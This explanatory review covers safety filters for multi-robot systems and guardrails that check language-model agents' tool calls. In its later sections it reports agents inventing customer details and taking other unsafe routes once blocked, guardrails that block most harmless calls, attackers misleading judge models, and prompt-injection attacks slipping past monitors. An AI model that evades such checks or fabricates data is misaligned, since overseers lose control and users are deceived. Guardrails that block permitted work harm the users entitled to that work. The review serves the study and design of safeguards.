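Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) show in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* that better safe sets for each pair do not solve the problem. They computed the largest safe set for two air taxis, which must fly at 60 knots or more and so cannot stop and wait. Two taxis that started near the edge of this set passed each other safely. When the researchers added a third, each pair still started inside its safe set and all three taxis tried to avoid each other, but they came closer than the permitted distance. The three taxis had started in what engineers call a leaky corner, a point that lies in every pair's safe set but outside the safe set for the whole group. Finding these corners exactly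 requires a calculation for all the agents together, which quickly becomes too large.

### Safe but stuck

The two robots on a line in the earlier example ended up just over 1 metre apart and almost stationary. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) proves that this always happens under a CBF filter with equal shares if each robot's goal lies on the same line, beyond the other robot.

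Suppose one controller commands 1 metre per second and the other 0.5. The faster robot's filter starts to slow it at a gap of 4.24 metres, and the slower robot's filter starts at 2.41 metres. From then on they slow down together, and the gap approaches 1 metre. A more aggressive controller on one robot changes when each starts to brake and where they stop, but both still stop. The controllers and the constraints all act along the line between the robots, so neither robot gets a command to move sideways.

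Three robots with identical controllers also get stuck when they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each has its goal on the far side of the centre. The triangle shrinks until its sides equal the minimum distance. Three real robots got stuck in the laboratory, and someone had to free them.

The filter solves an optimisation problem, and the conditions that any optimal solution must satisfy show what a deadlock looks like. Let $p_i$ be the position of a stuck robot, $g_i$ its goal, $k_i$ the gain of its controller and $D$ the minimum distance. Then

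$$k_i(g_i-p_i)+\tfrac12\sum_j\mu_{ij}(p_i-p_j)=0,\qquad \mu_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \mu_{ij}\big(\|p_i-p_j\|^2-D^2\big)=0.$$

Grover and colleagues interpret this as a balance of forces. The first term pulls the robot towards its goal, and the sum pushes it away from its neighbours, with $\mu_{ij}$ as the strength of each push. The last condition means that only neighbours at exactly the minimum distance push. A stuck robot is therefore at the minimum distance from at least one other robot, and the pushes cancel the pull.

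For two robots, the forces can balance only if both robots and both goals lie on one line, so any small offset from that line upsets the balance. In tests with real wheeled robots, sensor noise made this alignment so hard to achieve that Grover and colleagues had to start the two-robot trial from a simulated deadlock. Three robots got stuck without such help. The number of possible arrangements grows quickly, from 4 for three robots to 18 for four, and the researchers' formula gives a minimum of almost 2 million for ten.

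An earlier version of the analysis, *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2019), covers robots with limited acceleration. The limits play no part in deadlock because a stuck robot commands zero acceleration, so stronger motors would not free it.

### Slack and the margin it needs

Some filters make a robot brake when its constraints conflict. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, point out that this can lead to deadlock. Their filter instead always finds an action, because it may relax the safety condition by an amount $\delta$, called slack:

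$$\dot h+\gamma h+\delta\ \ge\ 0.$$

A penalty on the slack $\delta$ discourages the filter from using more slack than it needs. The robot in the middle has $h=3$ for each neighbour. If it stands still, $h$ falls at a rate of 4, so standing still requires a slack of 1.

If the slack never exceeds $\delta_m$, a system that starts with $h$ positive keeps it above $-\delta_m/\gamma$. With $\gamma=1$ and a slack of at most 0.19, two robots that should stay 1 metre apart could come as close as 0.9 metres. With a slack of 1, the bound allows a distance of zero, so it guarantees nothing. The middle robot's filter returns an action, but its neighbours will still reach the 1-metre limit a second later if they keep approaching.

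Rostomyan and colleagues compensate for slack by giving the filter a larger distance, $D_0$, than the distance $D$ that the robots need:

$$D_0^2\ \ge\ D^2+\frac{\delta_m}{\gamma}.$$

For a slack of 0.19, this means keeping 1.09 metres instead of 1. The designer has to recalculate $\delta_m$ for each candidate distance, because a larger distance can also require more slack. Raising the penalty on slack does not remove all of it. If the robots are stationary and slightly inside the larger distance, no acceleration satisfies the original condition at that moment, whatever the penalty.

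### The most urgent pair first

Choi and colleagues' method avoids conflicts between constraints by having the filter deal with one neighbour at a time. Each agent calculates the barrier function for every neighbour in range and picks the neighbour with the lowest value, which is the most urgent. The filter then corrects the proposed action for that neighbour only.

However, the filter does not protect the other neighbours at that moment. If the left neighbour in the example is slightly closer, the robot in the middle moves right at 0.25 metres per second and now closes on the right neighbour at 1.25 metres per second. The right neighbour soon becomes the more urgent of the two, and the robot turns back.

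Choi and colleagues therefore train the agents to avoid such situations. They calculate a conflict range, beyond which a neighbour cannot force a violation however badly it behaves. For small drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart, the range is 1 metre. An agent can stay safe if all but one of its neighbours stay out of this range. During training, each agent receives a penalty when two or more neighbours are within range and approaching, but not when only one is.

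With eight simulated drones, twice as many as in training, this method had no near-collisions, while two other methods had drones too close together in about 9 per cent of the recorded data. In a test with three real drones that had to pass through the same two waypoints, the policy trained with the filter took 12.95 seconds. A policy trained without the filter took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint and that drone had to go round again.

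Choi and colleagues also simulated air taxi traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area, with eight taxis merging into one corridor or 16 flying along two corridors that cross. Near-collisions are shown as a share of the recorded data:

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near-collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
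| Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method was fastest in both cases, but where the corridors crossed, it was hardly safer than training without a filter. Training with the filter alone more than doubled the near-collisions there. The formal guarantee covers only pairs of agents, and a neighbour's manoeuvre to avoid one agent can still interfere with its manoeuvre to avoid another.

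Airliners already carry a last-resort system of this kind, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which dates from the 1980s. It separates aircraft vertically, which works best when one climbs while the other descends. According to Choi and colleagues, TCAS and its successor, ACAS X, both assume that no more than two aircraft are involved in a conflict. Traffic planning further ahead normally ensures this. Aviation therefore avoids most conflicts between constraints by keeping a third aircraft away, which may not be possible with dense air taxi traffic.

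### One robot for each constraint

When two robots both react to the same danger, they may do more than is necessary. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) proposes assigning each pair's constraint to only one of the two robots. This could allow the robot in the middle to stand still. If each neighbour takes responsibility for its own side and slows from 1 to 0.75 metres per second, both pairs satisfy the CBF rule.

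The robots decide by auction. Each calculates how far it would have to depart from its nominal acceleration to satisfy the constraint alone, and bids the square of that amount. On a line, if the pair needs a separating acceleration of $A$ and robot $i$ already plans $a_i$, the bid is

$$J_i=\big(\max\{A-a_i,\,0\}\big)^2.$$

Suppose the pair needs to accelerate apart at 2 metres per second squared. Robot 1 already plans to accelerate away at 1, so it bids 1. Robot 2 plans no acceleration and bids 4. Robot 1 takes the constraint because its bid is lower. A robot that would exceed its motor limits bids infinity. Each robot can take only a limited number of constraints, and if neither robot in a pair can comply alone, both temporarily enforce the constraint.

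Autenrieb and Spiller simulated three, eight and 20 agents in a square 6 metres wide and report that the agents kept their distance from each other. But they give no figures for a filter without the auction, so we don't know how much the auction helps.

Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation*, replace the auction with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables can only be whole numbers. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if robot $i$ is responsible for avoiding robot $j$, and 0 otherwise. A coordination layer that knows all the interactions solves

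$$\min_z\ \sum_{(i,j)}J_{ij}\,z_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad z_{ij}+z_{ji}\ge 1\ \text{ for every pair,}$$

and sends the result to the robots.

This version is simple to solve because each pair can choose the robot that needs the smaller change in velocity, without considering any other pair. But it ignores the main difficulty in a crowd. In the example, the robot in the middle can avoid either neighbour by changing its velocity by only 0.25 metres per second, but if the program gives it both constraints, it has to move both ways at once. The safety theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every robot can satisfy any set of constraints it receives. Choosing shares by considering the whole crowd, as Sah and Keshavan did, addresses this problem more directly.

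The theorem also requires the responsible robot to estimate what its neighbour will do, and the neighbour must not accelerate towards it more than estimated. A similar estimate goes wrong in the example if the middle robot takes only the left constraint. It then moves right at 0.25 metres per second, while the right neighbour, expecting it to stand still, slows to 0.75. They approach each other at 1 metre per second, which is over the limit, although both have done what they agreed to.

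### Breaking the symmetry

Since a two-robot deadlock depends on exact alignment, a small random push will often end it. Grover and colleagues reject this method because the robots may get stuck again and the push itself can break the safety rule. Instead, their robots detect that they have stopped short of their goals, then circle each other at exactly the minimum distance until they have swapped places and each has a clear path to its goal.

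Two robots that use this manoeuvre to leave a deadlock provably do not fall back into it, and the method extends to three robots that are all at the minimum distance from each other. The manoeuvre needs more room to turn than a narrow doorway provides. The robots also stay on the edge of the safe set throughout, so they have no margin for sensing error.

*Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Zinage et al., 2023) presents a method meant to prevent deadlock by changing only the robots' speeds. Suppose two robots of length $l$ approach a doorway from the same distance $d$ at almost the same speed. For one to get completely through before the other arrives, it must travel $d+l$ while the other travels $d$, so it must move about $1+l/d$ times as fast as the other. For robots half a metre long, this ratio is 1.25 when they start 2 metres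 from the doorway and 2 when they start half a metre away.

Chandra and colleagues require one robot to move at least twice as fast as the other, and look for the smallest joint change in their speeds that achieves this. If the robots are moving at 1 and 0.9 metres per second, the faster one speeds up to 1.16 and the slower one drops to 0.58. With three robots at a doorway, they found that speeds in the ratio 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 work.

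A person may not cooperate, so the robot makes the whole speed change itself to reach the required 2:1 ratio. If the robot is moving at 0.9 metres per second and the person is walking at 1, the robot slows to 0.5. If the robot is moving at 1 and the person at 0.9, the robot needs to speed up to 1.8. Two of the robots in the experiments could not do this because their top speed is 1.5.

If the robots' speeds are exactly equal, a central auctioneer decides who goes first. Each robot bids according to how urgent its trip is, and a robot that goes ahead is charged for the delay it causes the others.

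### A matrix of yielding preferences

Rostomyan and colleagues let an operator say who should usually give way without fixing the order in advance. Their robots drive along straight corridors that cross. One central computer collects all their positions and speeds and chooses all their accelerations, $u_1,u_2,\ldots$

The preferences are numbers $q_{ij}$ in a yielding matrix. For two robots with a maximum deceleration of $B$, the matrix adds this cost to the usual cost of departing from the nominal controls:

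$$(q_{12}+q_{21})\,u_1u_2-B\,(q_{12}-q_{21})(u_1-u_2).$$

If $q_{12}$ is larger than $q_{21}$, the cost is lower when robot 1 accelerates more than robot 2, so robot 2 tends to yield. The yielding matrix influences the robots before the safety constraint forces a correction, while the weights that Remy and colleagues used to divide responsibility have an effect only once it does.

How early the robots react depends on the weight $\nu$, between 0 and 1, given to the nominal controls. In the simulations, two robots started from rest, 30 metres from the crossing, and aimed for 3 metres per second. With $\nu=0.9$ and preferences $q_{12}=2$ and $q_{21}=1$, the formula gives starting accelerations of 3 and 2.91 metres per second squared. The robots set off almost together, and robot 2 slowed down near the crossing. Swapping the preferences reversed the crossing order. With $\nu=0.1$ and preferences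 of 0.1 and 0.05, the starting accelerations are 3 and 0.81, so robot 2 yields from the beginning and takes longer to arrive.

The controller rules out deadlock if one robot has priority over each of the others and every nominal controller would accelerate its robot from a standstill. When all the robots are stationary, the safety condition does not depend on their accelerations, so the preferences determine those accelerations and the robot with priority starts to move. The slack and the larger margin allow this without breaking the safety guarantee.

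That margin takes up a lot of space. At most one robot may be inside the conflict region around the crossing. The region's radius is the shortest stopping distance of any robot plus the margin. The simulated robots have a radius of 1 metre and need a margin of just over 1.41 metres in corridors that cross at right angles, but the controller used 4 metres. It also assumed that the robots could brake at only 1.02 metres per second squared, although they could brake at 3.4. At 3 metres per second, the region therefore has a radius of 8.4 metres, about three times the 2.7 metres that full braking and the smaller margin would give.

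The central computer took 1.4 milliseconds on average to choose the accelerations. But Rostomyan and colleagues simulated only two robots, and every robot depends on that computer.

### Lying, refusing and being stubborn

Autenrieb and Spiller's auction works only if the robots bid truthfully. If robot 1 in the example bids 5 instead of 1, robot 2 takes the constraint with its bid of 4, and robot 1 avoids the effort without any penalty. Reporting the same false cost would also distort the integer program's result. A robot could also always claim to be at its motor limits, but if its neighbour does the same, both have to enforce the constraint.

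A robot can get the same advantage without lying. The bid depends on the nominal acceleration, so a more aggressive plan produces a higher bid. If robot 1's controller proposes accelerating towards robot 2 at 1 metre per second squared, its honest bid is 9, and robot 2 becomes responsible. A nominal policy trained by reinforcement learning to reach its goal quickly could learn this by itself. Autenrieb and Spiller avoid the problem by assuming that the agents have similar commands and limits.

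The tie-breaking auction of Chandra and colleagues is better protected against false bids because its charge is designed so that each robot does best by bidding its true urgency. Suppose going first instead of second is worth 5 to robot 1 and 3 to robot 2. If the winner pays what the delay costs the other, robot 1 pays 3 and still gains 2. Robot 2 could win by exaggerating, but would then pay 5 for something worth 3. This protection works only if the robots' owners care about the charges. The auction also uses random stand-ins for the other robots' bids when calculating the charge, which may weaken the incentive to bid honestly.

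Ignoring a safety constraint is more dangerous when only one robot is responsible for enforcing it. Suppose two robots are 2 metres apart, each approaching at 1 metre per second, and robot 2 is responsible for the constraint but ignores it. Robot 1's filter leaves its speed unchanged, so they reach the minimum distance in half a second. When they shared responsibility equally, this took 0.84 seconds because robot 1 slowed down. The auction removes duplicated effort that also serves as a backup. Autenrieb and Spiller keep some of that backup by having robots always enforce the constraint with certain very close neighbours, whoever won the auction.

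Rostomyan and colleagues tested a case in which robot 1, which had priority, stopped obeying the central controller 10 metres from the crossing and braked as hard as it could. Robot 2, which had been yielding, went first instead. If robot 1 breaks down inside the conflict region, robot 2 stops safely at the edge but has to wait there until someone removes robot 1. The researchers did not test a robot that refuses to brake. The controller's guarantee does not cover that case, because it chooses both accelerations together and the guarantee depends on both robots carrying them out.

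Under several of these rules, an agent can gain by refusing to yield. Chandra and colleagues' robot slows down for anyone who is moving faster, which people could exploit just as drivers could exploit a robot that has learned to give way to faster cars. Under the layered method, the robot corrects only for the neighbour that poses the most urgent threat, not for one that keeps its distance. Choi and colleagues also offer a worst-case version of their filter for uncooperative neighbours, but like other robust filters, it still lets the neighbour go first.

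The yielding matrix does not reward stubbornness in this way, because the operator sets the preferences and a robot cannot raise its own by refusing to yield. That could change if the operator adjusted the matrix to improve traffic flow, since giving priority to a robot that often refuses to yield would reduce delays.

None of these remedies helps the robot in the middle if neither neighbour slows down. It has to move aside while the gaps are still wide, before it is caught between them.

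## How do safety filters for language-model agents work, and what can they guarantee?

The robot caught between two neighbours had no safe action, since even standing still led to a collision. A software agent can usually avoid causing harm by doing nothing; an unsent email, for example, cannot leak anything. Most guardrails therefore rely on blocking actions. This is enough to enforce some rules perfectly, but a blocked assistant may not finish its task, and doing nothing is sometimes dangerous.

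### How a guardrail handles a tool call

A language model produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request such as "transfer 70 euros to the plumber" that ordinary software carries out. The guardrail checks the call before the software runs it. In safety-filter terms, the language model is the nominal policy and the tool call is its proposed action.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that sends email and makes payments under three rules. It may not transfer more than a fixed amount per day to any one recipient, send anything after the user has revoked its access, or email private data to anyone not on an approved list.

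Suppose the daily limit is 100 euros and the assistant has already paid the plumber 60 today when it proposes another 70. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that would first collect the facts it needs from the account records and its own log of earlier calls. It ignores claims about those facts in the conversation, so the assistant can't get a payment approved by writing that the user has agreed. If a fact is missing, the guardrail blocks the call. If the rules permit the call, the guardrail logs it before carrying it out, so the assistant can't pay twice when the bank's reply gets lost.

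Here the total would reach 130 euros, so the guardrail has to block the transfer or change it. Sankar and colleagues wrote software that searches for a similar call the rules permit, such as a transfer of 40 euros. The smaller transfer is useful only if it still serves the purpose of the payment. They tried the search on 252 calls that their guardrail had blocked because of a wrong value, such as an amount or a payment method. It found a permitted alternative for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. The search ran after the tests had ended, so the agents never received these corrections.

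Other guardrails return an explanation of the problem and leave the correction to the model. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the model can either give up or propose a revised call, which the guardrail checks again. The design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) limits the number of attempts, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. The guardrail in *MENTOR* (2026) can intervene earlier, while the model is writing a tool call, by changing the probabilities of the model's next words. This resembles pre-shielding, where the learner chooses from a list of allowed actions.

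### Exact rules and judged rules

A program can check the payment limit with a counter for each recipient and day. If $s$ is the amount already paid to this recipient today, $v$ the proposed payment and $c$ the limit, the guardrail allows the payment when

$$s+v\ \le\ c.$$

The rule about revoked access is even simpler, because the program only has to remember whether the user has revoked it.

For the third rule, a program can check whether the recipient is on the approved list, but whether a message contains private data depends on its meaning. "She starts treatment on Monday" contains no name or number, yet it may tell the recipient that somebody is ill. The guardrail therefore needs a judge, usually another language model, to read the proposed message and give it a risk score. The guardrail blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold. It can err by letting a violation through (a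 miss) or by blocking a harmless message (a false block).

A judge that reads one message at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several messages. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) criticise existing guardrails for largely treating safety as a property of single outputs in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. For example, three emails might together identify a patient even if none of them would alone.

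Exact rules can also depend on a judge. *MENTOR* applies exact rules to events, but a language model must first extract those events from free text. In the tests by Sankar and colleagues, a language model simulated the screen on which customers confirm a transaction and sometimes recorded a confirmation wrongly. The exact rule "pay only after confirmation" can't correct such errors.

Someone also has to write the rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of descriptions into a formal planning language. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to draft their rules but corrected them by hand.

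### What a guardrail can enforce exactly

Ray asks which rules a guardrail can enforce if it always gets correct answers to the yes-or-no questions that those rules depend on. Here, a guardrail enforces a rule if the executed actions never break it, whatever the agent proposes, and if the guardrail never changes a sequence of proposals that obeys it. Without the second condition, a guardrail that blocked everything would meet the definition.

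Ray proves that a guardrail can enforce a rule if and only if every violation happens at a definite moment that a program can recognise from the actions so far. For the payment limit, that moment is the transfer that takes the total above 100 euros, so the guardrail only has to keep a running total and block that transfer.

No guardrail of this kind can enforce the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An assistant that has paid but not confirmed could still confirm later, so it has never definitely broken the rule. But the guardrail has to allow or block the payment when the assistant tries to make it. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also stops an assistant that would have confirmed.

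The general proof follows the same reasoning. If a violation does not occur at any definite moment, the agent could still go on to obey the rule after every step. The guardrail must therefore allow every step, and so it allows the whole violation. A designer can avoid this by choosing a different rule, such as "make no new payment until the last one is confirmed".

Designers may also want software that warns them if a set of rules can never block anything, which would suggest a mistake. Ray proves that no program can do this for all rules if they may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, because two such counters can simulate any computer program. The check is still possible for rules whose counters only go up and are compared only with fixed numbers. Daily payment limits meet these conditions because each day gets a new counter, so none has to be reset.

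### Misses and false blocks

For the rule about private data, a stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Let $I$ be everything the guardrail knows about a proposed message. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible guardrail blocks the message when

$$\frac{P(I\mid\text{violation})}{P(I\mid\text{harmless})}\ \ge\ t,$$

with a suitable rule for ties. The designer chooses $t$ to get an acceptable miss rate. No other use of the same information gives fewer false blocks at that miss rate, so any further improvement requires better information.

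Small miss rates add up over a long task. If the judge misses each violation with probability $\beta$, independently of the others, and the agent proposes $H$ violations, at least one gets through with probability

$$1-(1-\beta)^H.$$

With a miss rate of 5 per cent and 20 attempts, this is 64 per cent.

Ray uses conformal prediction to choose the threshold from the scores of known violations. In a test of 23 judges on 132 written instructions, 35 of which were violations, every guardrail blocked everything when the target miss rate was 5 per cent. The test used half of the violations, 17 or 18, to set the threshold, but a 5 per cent target requires at least 19. With a target of 10 per cent, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1 per cent of violations but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions.

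False blocks can be much rarer with a good judge and easier material. On a separate set of 60 labelled tool calls, with the same 10 per cent target, a filter using a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58 per cent of harmless calls, while one using a related 7-billion-parameter judge blocked only 3 per cent. The guarantee also requires future violations to resemble the known ones. Deliberate attempts to mislead the judges caused 8 out of 11 to miss significantly more violations. Exact rules, such as the payment limit, don't depend on a judge.

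The same trade-off appears in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who keep clicking "approve" eventually stop paying attention. Anthropic therefore added a classifier that checks tool calls. This became the default for new sessions on several plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

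The blog gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's test results from March. The classifier's first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls, and the complete system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6 per cent and the complete system missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be several points higher or lower. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow some risky actions, and recommends using auto mode in isolated environments.

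### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

These error rates apply to a fixed set of proposed calls. When a guardrail blocks a call, the agent reads the refusal and tries something else, so the guardrail changes which calls it later has to evaluate. This is an interaction-driven shift, like the one caused by a robot that drives closer to cyclists.

Ray uses two hypothetical agents to show why tests without the guardrail can't reveal its effect. Each agent makes two proposals. The first is a violation half the time, and the judge can't tell when. If the guardrail allows the first proposal, both agents' second proposals are always harmless. If the guardrail blocks it, one agent's second proposal is still harmless, but the other's is a violation half the time. Without a guardrail nothing is blocked, so the records look identical for both agents.

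To prevent every violation, the guardrail must block each agent's first proposal and the second agent's second proposal. It therefore blocks an average of 0.5 harmless proposals per run for the first agent and 1 for the second, a difference that no analysis of the earlier records could have predicted.

A guardrail that allows for this effect doesn't simply use a fixed threshold. If $p$ is the probability that a proposal is a violation, $\lambda$ the cost of a violation and $w$ the cost of a false block, it should block when

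$$\lambda p-w(1-p)\ \ge\ \Gamma,$$

where $\Gamma$ is how much more the rest of the task is expected to cost after a block than after an approval. With $\lambda=9$, $w=1$ and $\Gamma=0$, the guardrail blocks anything with at least a 10 per cent chance of being a violation. If a block tends to make the agent try something worse, so that $\Gamma=1$, the threshold rises to 20 per cent.

A guardrail can also block fewer harmless proposals if it keeps a record of what it has already blocked. In another of Ray's two-step examples, the second proposal always gets the same risk score, but it is a violation 60 per cent of the time if the blocked first proposal looked risky and 2 per cent of the time if it looked safe. To keep violations to 5 per cent of runs, a guardrail with memory blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for one that uses only the current score and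 step.

Ray then tested real guardrails on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The agent went through 949 episodes without a guardrail and the same 949 with each of two guardrails:

| | No guardrail | Lenient guardrail | Strict guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
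| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict guardrail prevented most attacks but blocked nearly four calls in five. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a guardrail, it blocked 85 per cent of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The lenient guardrail's smaller reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

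Ray repeated the 389 episodes from the other three areas and compared each one with and without a guardrail. The attack succeeded only without the strict guardrail in 34 episodes and only with it in 5. For the lenient guardrail, the numbers were 29 and 22, so it seemed to create almost as many successful attacks as it prevented.

Ray attributes the new attacks to blocks that sent the agent down a different path. Some may instead have occurred because the agent doesn't behave identically each time. Without a guardrail, attacks succeeded in 45 of these 389 episodes in the first run and 38 in the second. Chance alone could perhaps explain the 5 new attacks, but 22 seems too many.

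Good results on fixed examples also did not carry over to working agents. Gemma-2-9B was the reference judge in the test on written instructions, but when it guarded a working agent, it did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of three thresholds. At the strictest threshold in banking, it blocked 35 per cent of calls, yet successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

### When refusing is unsafe

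Ray's theorem assumes that blocking an action has no effect on the outside world. This is reasonable for rules about what the assistant may do, but some harm happens unless somebody acts. Suppose the rent will leave the user's account on Friday and the assistant proposes moving savings into that account to cover it. A guardrail that blocks the transfer breaks no payment rule, but the account will be overdrawn.

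Pandya and colleagues therefore define safety by outcomes and give the guardrail a fallback policy other than refusal. Let $\ell(s)$ be the margin before failure in state $s$, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. The safety value function is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent does its best to stay safe. This is the value function from the safety game with the opponent removed.

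One test used a simulated online shop. The agent could remove at most five items from an overfull cart before checkout, and the total then had to be under 50 dollars. Suppose the cart holds five items at 15 dollars and five at 8, for a total of 115. Removing the five expensive items leaves 40 dollars, 10 below the limit. If the agent removes one cheap item first, the lowest total it can reach is 47 dollars. If it removes two, the lowest is 54, so it can no longer meet the limit even though it has three removals left. A guardrail that checks only one step ahead does not flag the removal of a cheap item, and one that blocks every removal leaves the cart at 115 dollars.

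Let $z$ be what the agent knows from the text it has read. The guardrail estimates $Q(z,a)$, the value that remains once the agent has taken action $a$. It allows the action if $Q$ is positive and otherwise switches to the action with the highest $Q$. Pandya and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to estimate $Q$ by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using the rule

$$Q(z,a)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell(s')+\lambda\min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'}Q(z',a')\Big\}.$$

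Here $s'$ and $z'$ result from the action, and $\lambda$ is now a discount factor below 1. The closer $\lambda$ is to 1, the more the estimate depends on dangers far in the future.

In the shop, the guardrail's fallback policy kept seven of eight carts within budget. GPT-4o did equally well without special training, and three smaller models kept four or five within budget. The test used only eight carts, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on other tasks.

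In a larger driving test, the model steered a simulated car between obstacles after reading a description of their positions. The trained fallback reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 39.5 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2 per cent for a controller with access to the exact state.

Pandya and colleagues then placed the guardrail around three other language models without retraining it. It intervened only when it predicted danger, and all three models succeeded more often with it than with the alternatives. A guardrail that could only stop the agent had the fewest failures, but this was because stopping ended the simulation, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Agents reached their goals no more often with this guardrail than without it.

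Adding a fallback to the stop-only guardrail hardly helped, even when the fallback worked well by itself. The monitor had learned to detect crashes only one step ahead, which was often too late to steer away.

In the third test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The driver reached the goal in 44.9 per cent of runs without advice and 64.2 per cent with it. For a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, the rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent, and the guardrail learned to phrase its warnings more urgently. But the researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre, so the guardrail only had to put it into words.

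None of this guarantees safety. In the driving test, the guardrail recognised only 56 per cent of the actions its fallback could not recover from, and would have allowed the rest. The method also needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action. Such simulators exist for driving, but one for emails would have to predict how people react.

### Blocked actions and finished tasks

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues highlight a study in which a guardrail intercepted up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They explain that the agents found other unsafe routes. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single study.

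The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two fairly small models as customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Before each action, the same model, in a separate role as verifier, checked the action against a written policy. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could try again, but after three rejections the system carried out the last proposal anyway.

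The results without a guardrail change the meaning of the headline figure:

| Model and task | Completed, no guardrail | Completed, with guardrail | Completed safely, no guardrail | Completed safely, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

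Safe completion was already close to zero. The guardrail hardly helped, though it didn't reduce safe completion in any of the four settings. With it, the agents used 2 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The survey's table of evidence lists the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the rate of safe success), but the study doesn't show this.

The 94 per cent figure applies to one model in the shop and counts rejected proposals rather than tasks. It is also hard to reconcile with the table, because that model completed the task unsafely in about 72 of its 345 guarded episodes in the shop. Automatic acceptance after three rejections can't explain these unsafe completions, since it happened in only 28 episodes of the whole study and led to a completed task in just one.

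Most of the violations were invented customer details. In one case without a guardrail, a customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode, and the test system accepted it. The verifier probably missed many of these inventions, in which case the 94 per cent figure mainly covers other violations.

Sankar and colleagues got a different result with exact rules, five other models and a newer version of the same benchmark. Their guardrail blocked every forbidden call. The agents completed 72.7 per cent of tasks without the guardrail, 68.9 per cent when it only reported that it had blocked a call, and 70.9 per cent when it also explained which rule the call had broken. The difference between 72.7 and 70.9 per cent could be due to chance. *RAIL Guard* (2026) also reports no measurable loss in task completion, which stayed between 34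 and 38 per cent while checks before each action raised the safety rate from 89.4 to 92.9 per cent.

The guardrail interfered little with the agents' tasks, partly because they rarely needed to break the rules to succeed. Sankar and colleagues found that, without the guardrail, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. When the guardrail blocked an action, the agents seldom found a permitted way to do the same thing. They did so for 5.5 per cent of blocked actions when given no explanation and 9.1 per cent when given one.

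The guardrail disrupted ordinary tasks much more on a second benchmark, where it was not authorized to approve any changes to records. It reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. In telecom, where ordinary tasks needed no changes to records, completion stayed at about 75 per cent.

An exact rule could also block the invented customer details. Sah and colleagues propose that a guardrail accept an identifier only if it appeared in the result of an earlier tool call. A program can check this without understanding the conversation. The rule would also have to accept details that the customer typed, or nobody could log in. The agent could then no longer log in as John Doe. To finish the task, it would still have to persuade the reluctant customer to identify themselves.

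## Do guardrails hold when many language-model agents interact?

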